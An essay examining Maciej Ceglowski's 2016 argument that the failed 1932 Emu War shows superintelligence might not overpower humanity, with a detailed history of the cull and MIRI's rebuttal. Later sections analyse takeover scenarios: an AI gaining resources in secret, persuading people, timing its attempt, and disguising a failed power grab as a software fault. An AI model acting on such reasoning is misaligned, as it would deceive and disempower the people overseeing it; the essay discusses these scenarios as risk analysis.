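# The Great Emu War as an argument against superintelligence takeover

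## What is the argument from emus?

The argument from emus is a short, half-joking argument against the fear that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, would overpower humanity. In November and December 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull the emus of Western Australia, large flightless birds that farmers wanted gone, but most of the birds got away. The press called it the Emu War. According to the argument, if armed and organised people can lose to birds, then superior intelligence does not guarantee victory, and humanity might be able to resist a much cleverer machine.

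Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and writer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, made the argument on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a technology conference in Croatia. His 45-minute talk was titled "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". In the text version, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the emus take up six sentences, about a hundred words.

### The case that Cegłowski attacks

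The talk is a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. As Cegłowski tells it, Bostrom's case starts from a machine that reaches human-level intelligence and can then redesign itself. Each improvement makes it better at redesigning itself, and because it works at the speed of electronics, it soon far surpasses people. Nothing ensures that its goals resemble human ones. The stock example is an AI running a paper clip factory that wipes out humanity to make paper clips from the iron in human blood. Such a machine would begin with persuasion, using its understanding of human emotions to talk people into giving it factories, custom DNA or an internet connection. Force could come later, and Cegłowski quotes a scenario of Bostrom's in which hidden nanofactories produce nerve gas or tiny missiles all over the world at once.

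Cegłowski breaks this case into six premises: thinking minds exist; the brain is ordinary matter, which electronics could in principle imitate; many kinds of mind are possible, some perhaps far smarter than ours; computers can still become much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work on a computer's timescale; and it would want to improve itself repeatedly. In January 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, published Matthew Gray's point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. Gray complimented Cegłowski on laying out Bostrom's full argument but corrected him on the sixth premise. Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would help with a great many goals, not that every general intelligence will want to improve itself.

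All six premises are about how a very intelligent machine might come to exist, and none covers what happens when it meets resistance. Only the conclusion moves from the machine's intelligence to power over people, and the example of the emus casts doubt on that step. Someone could accept every premise and still think the machine might lose.

### The inside view and the outside view

Cegłowski sorts his objections into an inside view and an outside view, and explains the difference with a story. Visitors in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. Taking the inside view means questioning them about the UFO and judging their answers on the merits. After an hour, they may have an answer for everything. Taking the outside view means noticing that they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concluding that they belong to a cult, however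 good their arguments sound. Cegłowski thinks the outside view is worth considering partly because, he admits, he is very easily persuaded.

By MIRI's count, the talk has eleven arguments of each kind. The outside arguments are about the believers. Cegłowski argues, for instance, that their belief looks like a religion, with a God and a promise of immortality, and that it gives rich technologists an excuse to seek power. The argument from emus is the fourth of the inside arguments, so Cegłowski offers it as a reason to think that Bostrom is wrong about the world, and it has to be tested like any other factual claim.

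In most of the other arguments on his list, Cegłowski disputes the premises. He doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a designer could maximise. A brilliant roommate of his did little but play World of Warcraft, so a brilliant machine might not want to improve itself. Brains are so densely interconnected that nobody could find and upgrade just the part that is good at brain surgery, and the same may be true of AI. An AI might also need a long childhood among people, at human speed. In the argument he calls Slavic pessimism, he disputes the proposed remedy instead. He argues that people who cannot build a secure webcam will not manage to write a flawless moral code for a machine on the first try, which if anything makes the danger look worse.

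### Two cats, then the emus

Two arguments about cats lead up to the emus, and each step answers an excuse that the one before it left open.

In the first, the physicist Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into a carrier. He can study the cat, predict some of its behaviour and think up ways to persuade it. But if the cat does not want to go in, Cegłowski says, Hawking can do nothing about it, even if he had devoted his whole career to the psychology of cats. Cegłowski expects the complaint that this is unfair, since Hawking was disabled, and replies that a new AI would be in much the same position, because it would sit on a server without a body and would have to talk people into doing things for it. He adds that a very wide gap in intelligence might make persuasion harder, because the cleverer party may be unable to think like the other, just as people cannot think like cats. He doubts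 that a smart enough mind can simulate any lesser one the way a fast computer can imitate a slow one.

The second cat belongs to Albert Einstein, who had a working body and was, according to Cegłowski, burly. Einstein can pick the cat up, but he has to use strength rather than his knowledge of physics, and the cat can fight back with its claws. Cegłowski concludes that even an AI with a body "might struggle to get us to do what it wants".

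An obvious objection is that Hawking and Einstein are each alone and unarmed, while human power over animals has mostly come from numbers, organisation and tools. Cegłowski uses the emus to answer this objection. He says that even groups of people with all their technology can find themselves "stymied by less intelligent creatures". In his telling, the Australian army drove out against the emus in fast pickup trucks carrying machine guns, but the birds won by refusing pitched battle, scattering and disappearing into the landscape.

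The stronger side also has a different aim in the emu example than in the cat examples. Hawking and Einstein want a cat to cooperate, whereas the soldiers wanted the emus dead and didn't need their cooperation. A takeover, in which AI gains control over humanity's future against its will, could happen by persuading people or by defeating them in a fight. The cats are relevant to persuasion, and the short comic passage about emus adds the only example relevant to a fight.

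### The argument in steps

Without the jokes, the emu passage comes to something like this:

1. The Australian soldiers were far more intelligent than the emus, and they had organisation, vehicles and machine guns as well.
2. They set out to kill the emus.
3. The emus scattered and avoided open battle, and the soldiers failed.
4. So a more intelligent side can lose to a less intelligent one, even when it is organised and armed.
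5. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would stand where the soldiers stood, and humanity would stand where the emus stood.
6. So a superintelligence might fail to overpower humanity.

The first three steps are historical claims that can be checked against records of 1932. Cegłowski states the fourth outright before he begins the story. He does not state the fifth and sixth in the emu passage. They carry over from the Einstein's cat argument, which is about an AI trying to get its way with people, since he introduces the emus as a way to "strengthen this argument further".

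In Cegłowski's argument, the AI is the army and people are the emus. These roles are easy to reverse. In a Hacker News discussion of the talk, started by thoughtpeddler (2026), one commenter summed up both the cats and the emus as showing that "we can't control it", which seems to make people the soldiers and the AI the emus.

The argument depends mostly on that comparison. The emus survived for particular reasons, so their survival is reassuring only if humanity has some of the same advantages, or others as good. Cegłowski does not say what these advantages would be, and he bases the comparison only on the gap in intelligence.

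### How much the emus are supposed to prove

The weak reading of the conclusion is that superior intelligence does not guarantee victory, and the strong reading is that a superintelligence would probably fail against humans.

Cegłowski's wording supports the weak reading. He says that groups of humans *can* find themselves stymied, that an AI with a body *might* struggle, and that there is "no guarantee" a vastly smarter being could think like a person. His examples grow more demanding from Hawking to the army, but his conclusion is still only about what could happen, and he never estimates how likely a human victory would be.

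The logic favours the weak reading too. If the emus won, that single case refutes the claim that the cleverer side always wins. To show that the cleverer side usually loses, or that a superintelligence would lose to humans, Cegłowski would need to know how often the less clever side wins such contests, and why. He cannot learn that from one cull in one Australian state, and he does not try to show it in the passage.

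The weak reading works better against the claim that disaster is certain than against the claim that it is possible. Cegłowski describes Bostrom as arguing that an intelligence explosion is "inevitable" given some modest assumptions, and he sums up the case by saying that whoever accepts the premises gets disaster. One counterexample seriously damages an argument like that, because it shows that the last step can fail. It does very little against someone who thinks that a superintelligence would have, say, a one-in-five chance of taking over, because that person is worried despite already believing that the machine would probably fail.

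MIRI's paraphrase falls between the two readings. Gray took the emus to suggest that an AI of superhuman ability is "less likely to be able to win conflicts" with people. A reader who lowered the AI's chances from 95 to 90 per cent after hearing about the emus would fully accept this claim and still expect humanity to lose. The paraphrase goes a little beyond Cegłowski's words, but it is a fair reading, since an argument that changed nobody's estimate would hardly be worth making. MIRI rejected even this version, arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side.

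Others have taken the argument to be much stronger. A commenter in the Hacker News thread summarized it as "It was hard for Australia to kill Emus, so we're safe." The emu passage doesn't claim that much. But Cegłowski calls the arguments for superintelligence "somewhat silly" and wants his audience to stop worrying about it, so listeners naturally take each item on his list as a reason to feel safe. The items make more sense as a cumulative case, in which each one only has to remove some of the confidence that Bostrom's case requires. The emu example can do that on the weak reading.

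### What the talk was for

Cegłowski also tells the story as a joke. He credits the emus with guerrilla tactics and with demoralising the enemy, and says that Australia has never recovered. Much of the talk is similarly comic. Earlier he imagines a robot built to be funny, which improves itself over a weekend until all of humanity dies laughing. He calls that story a caricature of Bostrom's argument, meant to "vaccinate" his listeners against it, and at the end he says he hopes they will leave "more immune to the seductions of AI". That aim gave him good reason to pick the funniest case of clever people losing to animals over the most representative one. It would be unfair to hold him to each detail of the war, but he is serious about the general claim he makes just before the story.

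He was worried about more immediate harms. He opens with the physicists who, before the first atomic test in 1945, had to work out whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Towards the end he imagines them so absorbed in that question that they forget they are making nuclear weapons, and he thinks people who fret about superintelligence are making the same mistake. For him, the pressing questions about machine learning are how people can use it to exploit others, and how they carelessly build immoral behaviour into automated systems. He singles out surveillance as a powerful system of social control run by people distracted by "a crazy idea". He does not mention the emus again, but he returns to Hawking's cat for his parting advice, which is not to let the geniuses who run the industry talk you into anything.

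Boing Boing, a culture and technology site, praised the talk soon after it appeared as an "expert puncturing" of AI alarmism. It recommended the talk again a decade later in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), which mentions Hawking's cat in its summary but not the emus. On Hacker News, the talk drew 580 comments in December 2016 and 248 in November 2018. Another long argument followed when thoughtpeddler reposted it in June 2026. Some readers still admired the talk, while others went through its list item by item and rejected the emu argument along with the rest.

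Cegłowski does not appear to have revised or repeated the emu argument since the talk. His CV, which dates from about 2026 because it counts seventeen years of solo work since 2009, lists the talk among his highlights, but under the wrong year, 2015. He describes it there as a critique of "hard takeoff" scenarios, in which a machine goes from human-level intelligence to far beyond it in a very short time. That description fits his objections about brain surgery and childhood better than it fits the emu argument, which isn't about how fast a machine might improve. The CV also says he is looking for work on the social and civilisational consequences of AI, with organisations that recognise "the transformative nature of the technology".

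## What happened in the Emu War?

Many of the farmers who asked for machine guns in 1932 were former soldiers. After the First World War, Australian governments settled veterans on the land, and about five thousand of them took up farms in Western Australia, often in dry districts where wheat was a risky crop. Only about 3,500 were left by 1929, according to Hall's *The Great Emu War*. During the Depression, the federal government urged farmers to grow more wheat and promised subsidies that never arrived, while the price kept falling. By October 1932 the farmers were threatening not to deliver their harvest.

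Emus breed inland and then move towards the coast in search of food and water, both of which the new farms offered. The birds ate some of the wheat, flattened much more and left gaps in the fences that let rabbits in. According to Scientific American's *The Great Emu War*, emus had legal protection until 1922, when the authorities reclassified them as vermin. From 1923, a bounty system paid people who killed emus and handed in proof.

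Most accounts put the number of emus around Campion and Walgoolan, the worst-hit districts, at about 20,000. The Rotorua Morning Post's *EMUS IN THOUSANDS* (1932), published on 11 October, gives "at least 7000". More birds may have arrived over the next few weeks, or people may have exaggerated the number as they retold the story.

### Pearce's conditions

In October a deputation of soldier-settlers met the Defence Minister, Sir George Pearce, in Perth and asked for machine guns. Pearce, a senator for Western Australia, explained his decision to the Senate on 18 November, in a speech recorded in Hansard (1932), the official record of parliament. He said rifles were no use because a man could shoot only one or two birds before the rest scattered. Ordinary fences were no use either, he said, because emus stepped over them or knocked them down.

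Pearce refused to hand army weapons to civilians. He agreed to send three regular soldiers with the guns, provided the State government paid their rail fares and the cost of the ammunition, which it would settle with the farmers. The soldiers would get no extra pay, and the operation would cost the federal government nothing.

Protecting the crops was the only reason Pearce gave the Senate, but historians have suspected others. Murray Johnson's 2006 article in the *Journal of Australian Studies*, the fullest scholarly account, suggests that Pearce may have wanted to show angry wheat farmers that the government was doing something. MeatEater's *The Great Emu War of 1932* quotes the article at length. Western Australia also had a growing secession movement, which got its referendum in 1933, so a federal minister had reason to look helpful there. Pearce agreed to the expedition without first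 telling the Military Board in Canberra, and a newsreel cameraman travelled with the soldiers. The evidence for these motives is circumstantial, but an expedition of three men at no federal cost looks more like a gesture than a serious plan to get rid of 20,000 birds.

The film reached cinemas in January 1933 as British Movietone News' *Western Australia Makes War on Emus*. Its shot list includes dead emus lying in the wheat and farmers holding and reloading the machine guns. Either the soldiers let farmers handle the guns despite Pearce's rule, or the cataloguer mistook soldiers for farmers.

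### The first phase, 2 to 8 November

The force consisted of Major G. P. W. Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery, Sergeant S. McMurray and Gunner J. O'Halloran. They had 10,000 rounds and two Lewis guns, which were light machine guns of First World War design. Rain in October scattered the emus and delayed the start.

On 2 November, near Campion, the soldiers found a flock of 40 to 50 birds, too far away for them to have much hope of hitting any. Settlers tried to drive the birds towards the guns, but the flock broke up and ran for the trees. The gunners hit a few at about 1,000 metres and killed perhaps a dozen from another flock later that day.

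The best chance of the campaign came two days later. Meredith set an ambush near a dam, and more than a thousand emus walked towards it. The gunners held their fire until the birds were within about a hundred yards. They killed ten or twelve before the gun jammed and the rest got away.

Meredith then moved south, where people had told him the birds were tamer, but he had little more success. He also tried mounting a gun on a truck. The truck could not catch the emus, and the ride was so rough that, in most accounts, the gunner never fired. Forces News instead says he could not fire accurately. Scientific American adds that one dead emu got tangled in the steering and sent the truck through a fence.

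By 8 November the party had fired 2,500 rounds, a quarter of its supply. Estimates of the number of birds killed vary tenfold. *The Emu War*, a local heritage account by Freegard, gives 50. Meredith put the figure at about 200, an army report soon afterwards gave 300, and the settlers claimed 500. These estimates imply between 5 and 50 rounds per bird, or about 12.5 by Meredith's figure.

Members of parliament mocked the expedition. Hansard (1932) for 8 November records a member asking Prime Minister Joseph Lyons who was responsible for "this farce" and who was paying for it. Lyons replied that the Defence Department was not paying. The Auckland Star's *WIN FOR EMUS* (1932) reported that someone had called out that the emus had won every round so far. Australian Geographic's *Looking back* says the Labor member A. E. Green made the remark in answer to a question about whether the soldiers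 would get a medal.

Pearce withdrew the guns the same day. He told the Senate that he had acted on reports in eastern states newspapers that the soldiers had shot only a few birds, and that he had assumed the reports were correct. So the first withdrawal was a reaction to bad press. The soldiers still had three-quarters of their ammunition and, according to Freegard, Meredith was very pleased with how the Lewis guns had performed.

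### The second phase, 13 November to 10 December

Pearce said the withdrawal caused a storm of protest from the wheat districts and from the State's premier, Sir James Mitchell. They told him that the guns had killed hundreds of birds and that thousands had come back once the shooting stopped. The government already had trouble with wheat farmers that week. Hansard (1932) records that on 10 November Pearce acknowledged a "substantial fall in the price of wheat" and announced £1,250,000 for the farmers in the greatest hardship. By 12 November he had agreed to send the guns back.

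Meredith's party killed about 40 birds in the first two days and very few on the third. The emus had become wary. But the season was dry and the birds had to drink, so the soldiers waited for them beside water, which worked better than anything else they tried. By 2 December Meredith was reporting about 100 kills a week. The operation ended on 10 December, once the farmers had brought in the wheat.

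Meredith claimed 986 definite kills for 9,860 rounds, exactly ten rounds a bird. MeatEater finds the ratio suspiciously neat, and the total also seems high. Four weeks at 100 birds a week makes about 400, and adding the 200 or 300 from the first phase gives 600 or 700. Only the settlers' figure of 500 for the first phase brings the total near 986. Meredith may have killed many more birds on some days that the surviving accounts leave out, but it seems safer to treat 986 as an upper estimate than as a count.

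Even if the figure of 986 birds is accurate, it is only about 5 per cent of 20,000, or 14 per cent of the 7,000 that the press reported in October.

Meredith also claimed that another 2,500 emus had died of their wounds, which would raise the share of the 20,000 killed to about 17 per cent. Popular Science's *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won* quotes Johnson's objection that nobody could have known how many birds the gunners had wounded, let alone how many of those died. Pearce had told the Senate that men went out after each burst to kill the injured birds, so the 2,500 were presumably birds that ran away. Some of those certainly lived, because one farmer ran down an emu with his truck and found five bullets in it, apparently from the first phase.

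Accounts disagree on whether the shooting helped the farmers. In August 1935 the *Coolgardie Miner*, a newspaper from the Western Australian goldfields, concluded that the method had "proved effective and saved what remained of the wheat". Johnson thinks it "highly probable" that the gunners made the losses worse, because each burst of fire sent frightened birds trampling through the ripening crop. The *Miner* was closer to the events, but farmers were again asking for machine guns at the time, and its claim supported their case. Neither side has harvest figures that separate the damage caused by the shooting from the damage the emus would have done anyway.

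### Why the guns failed

A machine gun is most useful against a crowd that stays put. Meredith had expected great herds, but the emus mostly moved in small groups and split up further when he fired. He told his superiors that an emu could run at 45 miles an hour, so after the first burst the gunner had the target in view only very briefly. Popular Science gives a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, at which an emu still covers a hundred yards in seven seconds.

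Emus often kept running after they were shot. Meredith saw one run half a mile with a fatal wound, and he compared the birds to tanks. The survivors also learned, and by the second phase they often stayed just outside the guns' effective range. They could hide in the scrub, and the ground was too rough for soldiers to chase them in a truck while firing a gun from the back. The only time a thousand of them came close, on 4 November, the gun jammed.

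All this explains why the soldiers killed so few birds for each round they fired. But the expedition was also far too small. Even if every round had killed an emu, their 10,000 rounds would have killed only half of the 20,000 birds. A Lewis gun fires about ten rounds a second, so the two guns could have fired all 10,000 rounds in less than nine minutes. At the best rate Meredith reported, 100 birds a week, the three men would have needed almost four years to kill all the emus, even if none bred. They then lost five days to ridicule in the weeks before the harvest.

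### The emus' "guerrilla tactics"

Cegłowski's line about guerrilla tactics almost certainly comes, perhaps through several retellings, from the Australian ornithologist Dominic Serventy. Serventy wrote that the gunners had dreamed of firing point-blank into massed emus, but the "Emu command had evidently ordered guerrilla tactics", and its army broke up into countless small units that made the military equipment "uneconomic". He was joking about the command, but "uneconomic" was a serious and fair judgement, since the soldiers had to wait a long time and use a lot of ammunition to kill a few birds from each small group.

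The behaviour behind the joke is ordinary for animals that live in groups and run from danger. A soldier told the press that each mob had a leader, a big black-plumed bird that kept watch while the others fed and stayed until they had reached safety. Some birds probably did act as lookouts, and the flocks did scatter. They also kept out of range, which suggests that they had learned from being shot at. None of this required the birds to have a plan or to know there was a war. A humorist in the *West Australian* made the same point in a mock communiqué of 12 November 1932, which Freegard reprints, where headquarters finally discovers that the enemy is "not aware of any war". In 1953 a Sydney newspaper listed guerrilla tactics among the soldiers' methods rather than the emus'.

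### Bounties, bullets and fences

Farmers asked for military help again, and the government refused. Some accounts date these requests to 1934, 1943 and 1948, while Freegard lists 1934, 1938 and 1943. The Press' *EMUS INVADE FARM LANDS* (1935) shows that there were also requests for machine guns in September 1935.

The government relied on the bounty system instead. Freegard reports that it put more money into bounties, and people claimed 57,034 of them over six months in 1934, about 58 times Meredith's total. In 1935 one local authority, the Northampton Road Board, paid for more than 4,000 heads and burned four tons of wood to dispose of them.

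Pearce had dismissed rifles because a man got only one or two birds before the rest fled. This mattered a lot for three soldiers on a short visit, but much less for farmers across the wheat country, who could shoot one or two birds whenever they saw them. Scattering made the emus safer from a machine gun, but farmers with rifles could still shoot them.

The killing went on for decades. In November 1950 the army minister, Josiah Francis, released 500,000 rounds of rifle ammunition to farmers, fifty times what Meredith had carried. Between 1945 and 1960 people killed 284,704 emus in Western Australia, roughly 18,000 a year. The State also built fencing that emus could not step over. According to Popular Science, the first stretch was 135 miles long and cost £52,000, and the fencing has since grown to nearly 850 miles. It keeps emus off the wheat but also blocks the movements of other native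 animals.

### How accurate is Cegłowski's version?

Some of the details in Cegłowski's joke make the human side look much stronger than it was.

The Emu War was never a national effort, and nobody planned to wipe out Australia's emus, although the Idle Words text says Australians "decided to massacre their native emu population". One minister lent two guns to a few farming districts in one state without telling his own Military Board, while other politicians laughed at him. The word "massacre" is less exaggerated than it sounds, since Serventy and a fellow ornithologist, Hubert Whittell, later described the episode as an attempt at mass destruction.

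The least accurate part is the "motorized units" in their fast pickup trucks. There were three soldiers, and they put one gun on one truck, which was too slow. They did most of their successful shooting while lying in wait near water. The mistake dates back to the war itself. The October press report said the farmers had asked for guns mounted on motor trucks, and the question in parliament on 8 November was about emus hunted from lorries, supposedly in Central Australia. Later writers have added more errors. Popular Science puts the gun on a Jeep, which did not exist until the Second World War.

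He is right that the emus avoided pitched battles, dispersed and disappeared into the landscape, though these were not literally "tactics". He is also right about the humiliation, which is one of the best-documented parts of the story. There is less evidence of demoralisation, since Meredith went back for a second attempt and the farmers kept asking for more military help.

Cegłowski's exaggeration matters most where he introduces the story as a case of people "using all their wiles and technology". The Australians of 1932 used very little of either. They had far more soldiers, guns and ammunition than Pearce sent, and they had aircraft. In 1943 farmers asked for bombs, and the government refused. So the record supports the narrower claim that a small, cheap and badly suited expedition failed against a large number of fast, scattered animals.

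The emus won in the sense that at least four-fifths of the 20,000 birds survived the army's campaign, even if all of Meredith's claims are true. But within two years, people with rifles were killing emus by the tens of thousands for a cash bounty, which makes the birds' victory a shaky model for a human victory over superintelligence.

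## Did the emus really win, and would humans?

In MIRI's reply to the talk, Matthew Gray accepts that the emus outmanoeuvred the soldiers but gives this little weight, because "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party". On this view, the cleverer side can lose an encounter, but it learns and eventually wins with better methods. Gray suspects that people imagine an even fight between humans and machines because science fiction needs one for the drama.

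Gray's first example is rats. People used to fight them with clubs and cats, and now they have traps, poison and birth control. Gray thinks people could probably engineer a disease that killed every rat, if they weren't worried about its other effects. The second example is a genetically modified mosquito that has only sons. Gray concludes that human dominance over other species is imperfect but growing quickly as knowledge accumulates. He infers that something much better than people at science and engineering could become dominant sooner and go further.

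### Mosquitoes and screwworms

The mosquito method works by removing females. A modified male has only sons, who inherit the gene and also have only sons. Suppose every male fathers 100 young. An ordinary male has 50 sons and a modified one has 100, so the ratio of modified to ordinary males doubles each generation. If modified males start as 1 per cent of all males, they are more than half after seven generations and over 90 per cent after ten. At that point, fewer than one in twenty of the next generation are female. Biologists call a gene that spreads by getting into more than its normal share of offspring a gene drive.

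In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a related gene drive, which makes females sterile, to wipe out caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main carriers of malaria. But by 2025 nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito in the wild, and that August Burkina Faso's government stopped a project working towards a release there. A reader commenting on an article in The Argument, an online magazine, uses this mosquito as a counterexample to the idea that intelligence brings control. The reader points out that people would gladly see it extinct but are nowhere close to achieving that.

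The comment is fair about the results so far, but the mosquito itself is only part of the reason for them. Much of the delay comes from people disagreeing about whether a release would be safe and who may decide. Gray's remark about rats depends on the same kind of restraint, since people hold back for fear of side effects. Whether a superintelligence would hold back in the same way depends on what it wanted, which we can't infer from the mosquito example.

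The New World screwworm is a better test, because people once got rid of it across a whole country. This fly's larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, wild animals, pets and occasionally people. As Gibbs (2026) explains in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, the American campaign released large numbers of sterile males. Wild females mated with them and produced no viable young, and the United States considered the fly eradicated in 1966. It then worked with other countries to push the fly south through Mexico and Central America. Because the sterile males sought out the females, people did not have to chase the flies, and being scattered did not protect the flies.

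The fly has since returned, with Panama and Costa Rica identifying a renewed outbreak in 2023. By June 2026 the screwworm was threatening the American cattle industry for the first time in over half a century, according to ABC News' *What to know about the New World screwworm fly and its reappearance* (2026). On 28 October, APHIS announced Arizona's first case, in a dog, in *USDA Confirms New World Screwworm in Arizona*. Gibbs reports 116 animal cases across the Southwest by 6 November, up nearly 55 per cent in about a week. Kite (2026) reports 128 by 12 November in *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations across Texas*. In *More New World screwworm cases are detected in Texas, New Mexico*, Scott (2026) reports that cases kept rising that month in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

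These numbers are small for a country with tens of millions of cattle, but they show that a victory of this kind has to be maintained. Sterile males leave no descendants, so the method works only while people keep breeding more of them. In June, *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026) reported agreement in both parties that the country was producing far too few sterile flies.

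So the long run in Gray's reply may have to be very long, and the weaker side can recover if the stronger one gets careless. The screwworm is still a poor model for human resistance. In its position, humanity would lose North America, retreat south for decades, and then regain some territory because the superintelligence had let its factories run down.

### How people got the better of the emus

The bounties support Gray less well than they first appear to. Meredith reported 986 confirmed kills in 1932, and two years later people claimed 57,034 bounties in six months. But the government had been paying bounties since 1923, nine years before it sent the guns. After its defeat, it learned to put more money into a dull method it already had rather than inventing a better one. Even that lesson spread slowly, as farmers were still asking for machine guns in the 1940s.

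The emus learned too, and within a fortnight they had become wary and often kept just out of range. But people had more kinds of things they could try. An emu that had been shot at could run sooner or stay further away, while people could stop shooting from ambush and pay thousands of others to shoot instead, or put up a fence. Learning the range of a Lewis gun didn't help the birds get past a fence.

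Emus on islands fared much worse. Smaller kinds once lived on King Island and Kangaroo Island, off Australia's southern coast, and both died out within a few decades of Europeans arriving at the start of the nineteenth century. Sealers hunted the King Island birds with dogs for meat. They had nothing like Meredith's weapons and no plan to exterminate the birds, but the birds were few and had nowhere to go, whereas mainland emus could retreat across most of a continent.

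That comparison counts against Cegłowski, because people who were hardly trying wiped out close relatives of the birds in his story. It also counts against a simple version of Gray's reply, because the sealers succeeded more because of geography than because of better science. The question for humanity is whether it would have an equivalent of the Australian interior, a place to retreat to that the machine could not reach or did not want. It helps that eight billion people live almost everywhere, but they depend on farms, ports and power lines, which, like the wheat and unlike the emus, cannot move away from a threat.

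### What were the soldiers trying to do?

The Emu War is weak evidence of what a country can do to emus, because Australia sent only three men with two guns. It could have sent a thousand soldiers, but the problem was some flattened wheat in a few districts, so a small effort was reasonable. A superintelligence attempting a takeover would presumably have a great deal at stake, and would probably try harder than Australia did.

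A superintelligence might not be able to send a larger force, however. Pearce chose to send a small one, but a machine in the early stages of a takeover might have only the accounts, money and equipment it could get in secret. On this reading, the expedition's weakness makes the comparison better, since the machine's first move might be just as underequipped. The Emu War can't show how much a clever mind could do from such a start, because Meredith never had to hide from the emus.

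The farmers wanted the emus off the wheat, not extinct. By that measure even the 1932 campaign is hard to judge, since accounts disagree on whether the guns helped the crop. Bounties and fences eventually gave the farmers most of what they wanted, while the emu remained a common bird. A machine that wanted land or electricity might likewise only want people out of the way, with no particular wish to kill them.

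### Survival and control

Most of the emus were still alive at Christmas 1932, so they won if winning means surviving. But this report defines a takeover as a loss of control over the future, whether or not anyone dies. By that standard, the emus were already doing badly before Meredith arrived, and they did worse afterwards. They could live freely only on land that people had no use for. They had no say when people reclassified them as vermin, paid bounties for killing them and eventually built hundreds of miles of fence across their route to food and water.

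The most serious problem with the argument from emus is that even if the comparison holds perfectly, the result is a takeover, though one far better than extinction. If humanity did as well against a superintelligence as emus did against Australia, most people would survive the first attack, many would die over the next thirty years, and the machine would decide where the rest could live.

The emus arguably lost nothing, since they had never controlled Western Australia. They had no plans for the wheatbelt, and life in the interior went on much as before. This makes the comparison even less comforting, because people do have plans, and losing the power to carry them out would be a loss to them.

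### If the first attempt fails

The emu story partly supports a better argument for Cegłowski's side than the one about survival. Meredith's ambush at the dam was a good plan, but a jammed gun ruined it. A superintelligence would foresee more possible failures than Meredith did, but nobody has ever taken over the world from humanity, so it would have no previous attempts to learn from and no safe way to rehearse the whole takeover.

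Scattered opponents also waste an attacker's strength, as people with no interest in AI have noticed. Clyde Russell's *Trump's Iran lesson from Australia's emus* (2026), a Reuters column from July, applied the Emu War to the American and Israeli war with Iran, arguing that superior firepower can fail against an opponent built to survive. *ইরান দমনে ব্যর্থ ট্রাম্প*, a summary in the Bangladeshi newspaper Daily Naya Diganta, gives more of the reasoning. Iran had spread out its command posts and weapons as the emus had spread out their flocks, and it could win just by surviving if the economic damage became more than President Trump could bear. In that account, fences dealt with the emus after the army left, so containment worked better than force.

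The summary leaves out the bounties, which killed far more emus than the army did, so force mattered more to the outcome than the lesson about fences implies. Iran also differs from the emus in an important way, because it could hurt the other side by attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, while the emus could only run away. The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's crude oil and liquefied gas.

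People could also hit back. The emus could do nothing to stop the guns returning five days after they left on 8 November, but if a machine tried to seize power and failed, people might shut it down, delete it and forbid anyone to build another. The repeated-encounters reply assumes that the cleverer side can try again after a failure. In all of Gray's examples it can, because failure does it little harm. Someone whose rat trap fails, for instance, loses only the trap. Cegłowski does not make this point, but it is probably the best defence of his conclusion.

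Humans' overall chance of winning depends heavily on whether a superintelligence can try again after it fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans have a 0.9 chance of winning each contest and that one loss is final. If the first failed attempt ends the threat for good, their overall chance is 0.9. If the contests keep coming, the chances multiply, and the probability that humans get through ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. For twenty contests, it is about 0.12.

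For the cases in between, let *p* be the chance that humans win a contest and *q* the chance that a failed attempt ends the threat. To avoid takeover, humans must win the first contest, and then either the threat must end or they must win every contest that follows. Their overall chance is therefore *S* = *p*(*q* + (1 − *q*)*S*), which rearranges to *S* = *pq* / (1 − *p*(1 − *q*)).

| What happens after humans win a contest | Chance that humans come through |
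|---|---|
| The threat always ends | 0.90 |
| The threat ends half the time | 0.82 |
| The threat ends one time in ten | 0.47 |
| The threat never ends, and there are ten contests | 0.35 |
| The threat never ends, and there are twenty contests | 0.12 |

If each human victory has an even chance of ending the threat, humans are almost as well off as if every victory were certain to end it. But a long series of victories that leave the threat in place ruins them.

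The calculations also keep the human chance of winning each contest at 0.9, whereas Gray argues that it would change. If the machine learns faster, so that the human risk of losing doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, humans have only about a 0.09 chance of surviving four contests. If people learn faster and their risk halves each time, their chance of surviving every contest stays above 0.8, however many there are. Much of the disagreement between Gray and the defender of Cegłowski is about two unknowns: whether a failed attempt would be the last, and who would learn more from it.

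A failed attempt would be the last only if people recognised it as an attempt, could still switch the machine off, and agreed to stop building others like it. Any of these conditions could fail. For example, a failed grab for power might look like an ordinary software fault, or one company might shut its system down while a rival carried on. A superintelligence that understood the stakes would also have a reason to wait until it expected to win, so 0.9 looks generous even for the first contest. But waiting would also be risky for the machine, since its makers might replace it in the meantime. A failure that people noticed would probably improve humanity's chances a lot, but they might not notice the first one.

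### Which conflicts to count

A serious risk of takeover requires only that the more intelligent side wins fairly often when it matters, so we would want to know how often it does. One upset refutes only the stronger claim that intelligence always wins, which Gray never makes.

The Emu War is a poor starting point for counting human wins and losses against animals, because it is famous for its result. The successful removal of rats from South Georgia is less famous. Conservators declared the sub-Antarctic island free of rodents in 2018, after years of dropping poison bait from helicopters. To sample fairly, a researcher would choose conflicts before looking at who won, then record what people were trying to do, how much they spent, and how things stood after one, ten and fifty years. The emus would look like winners after one year but not after ten, and the screwworm would look beaten for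 half a century but less so afterward.

A count of human conflicts with other species would also have to include the species that people destroyed without meaning to. People have deliberately eradicated very few species worldwide, and the clearest cases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, are viruses. But they have driven hundreds of animal species extinct since 1500 by hunting for food, clearing land or bringing in rats and cats. Counting only deliberate campaigns would miss most of these extinctions. The paper clip machine in Cegłowski's own summary of Bostrom also kills people as a by-product.

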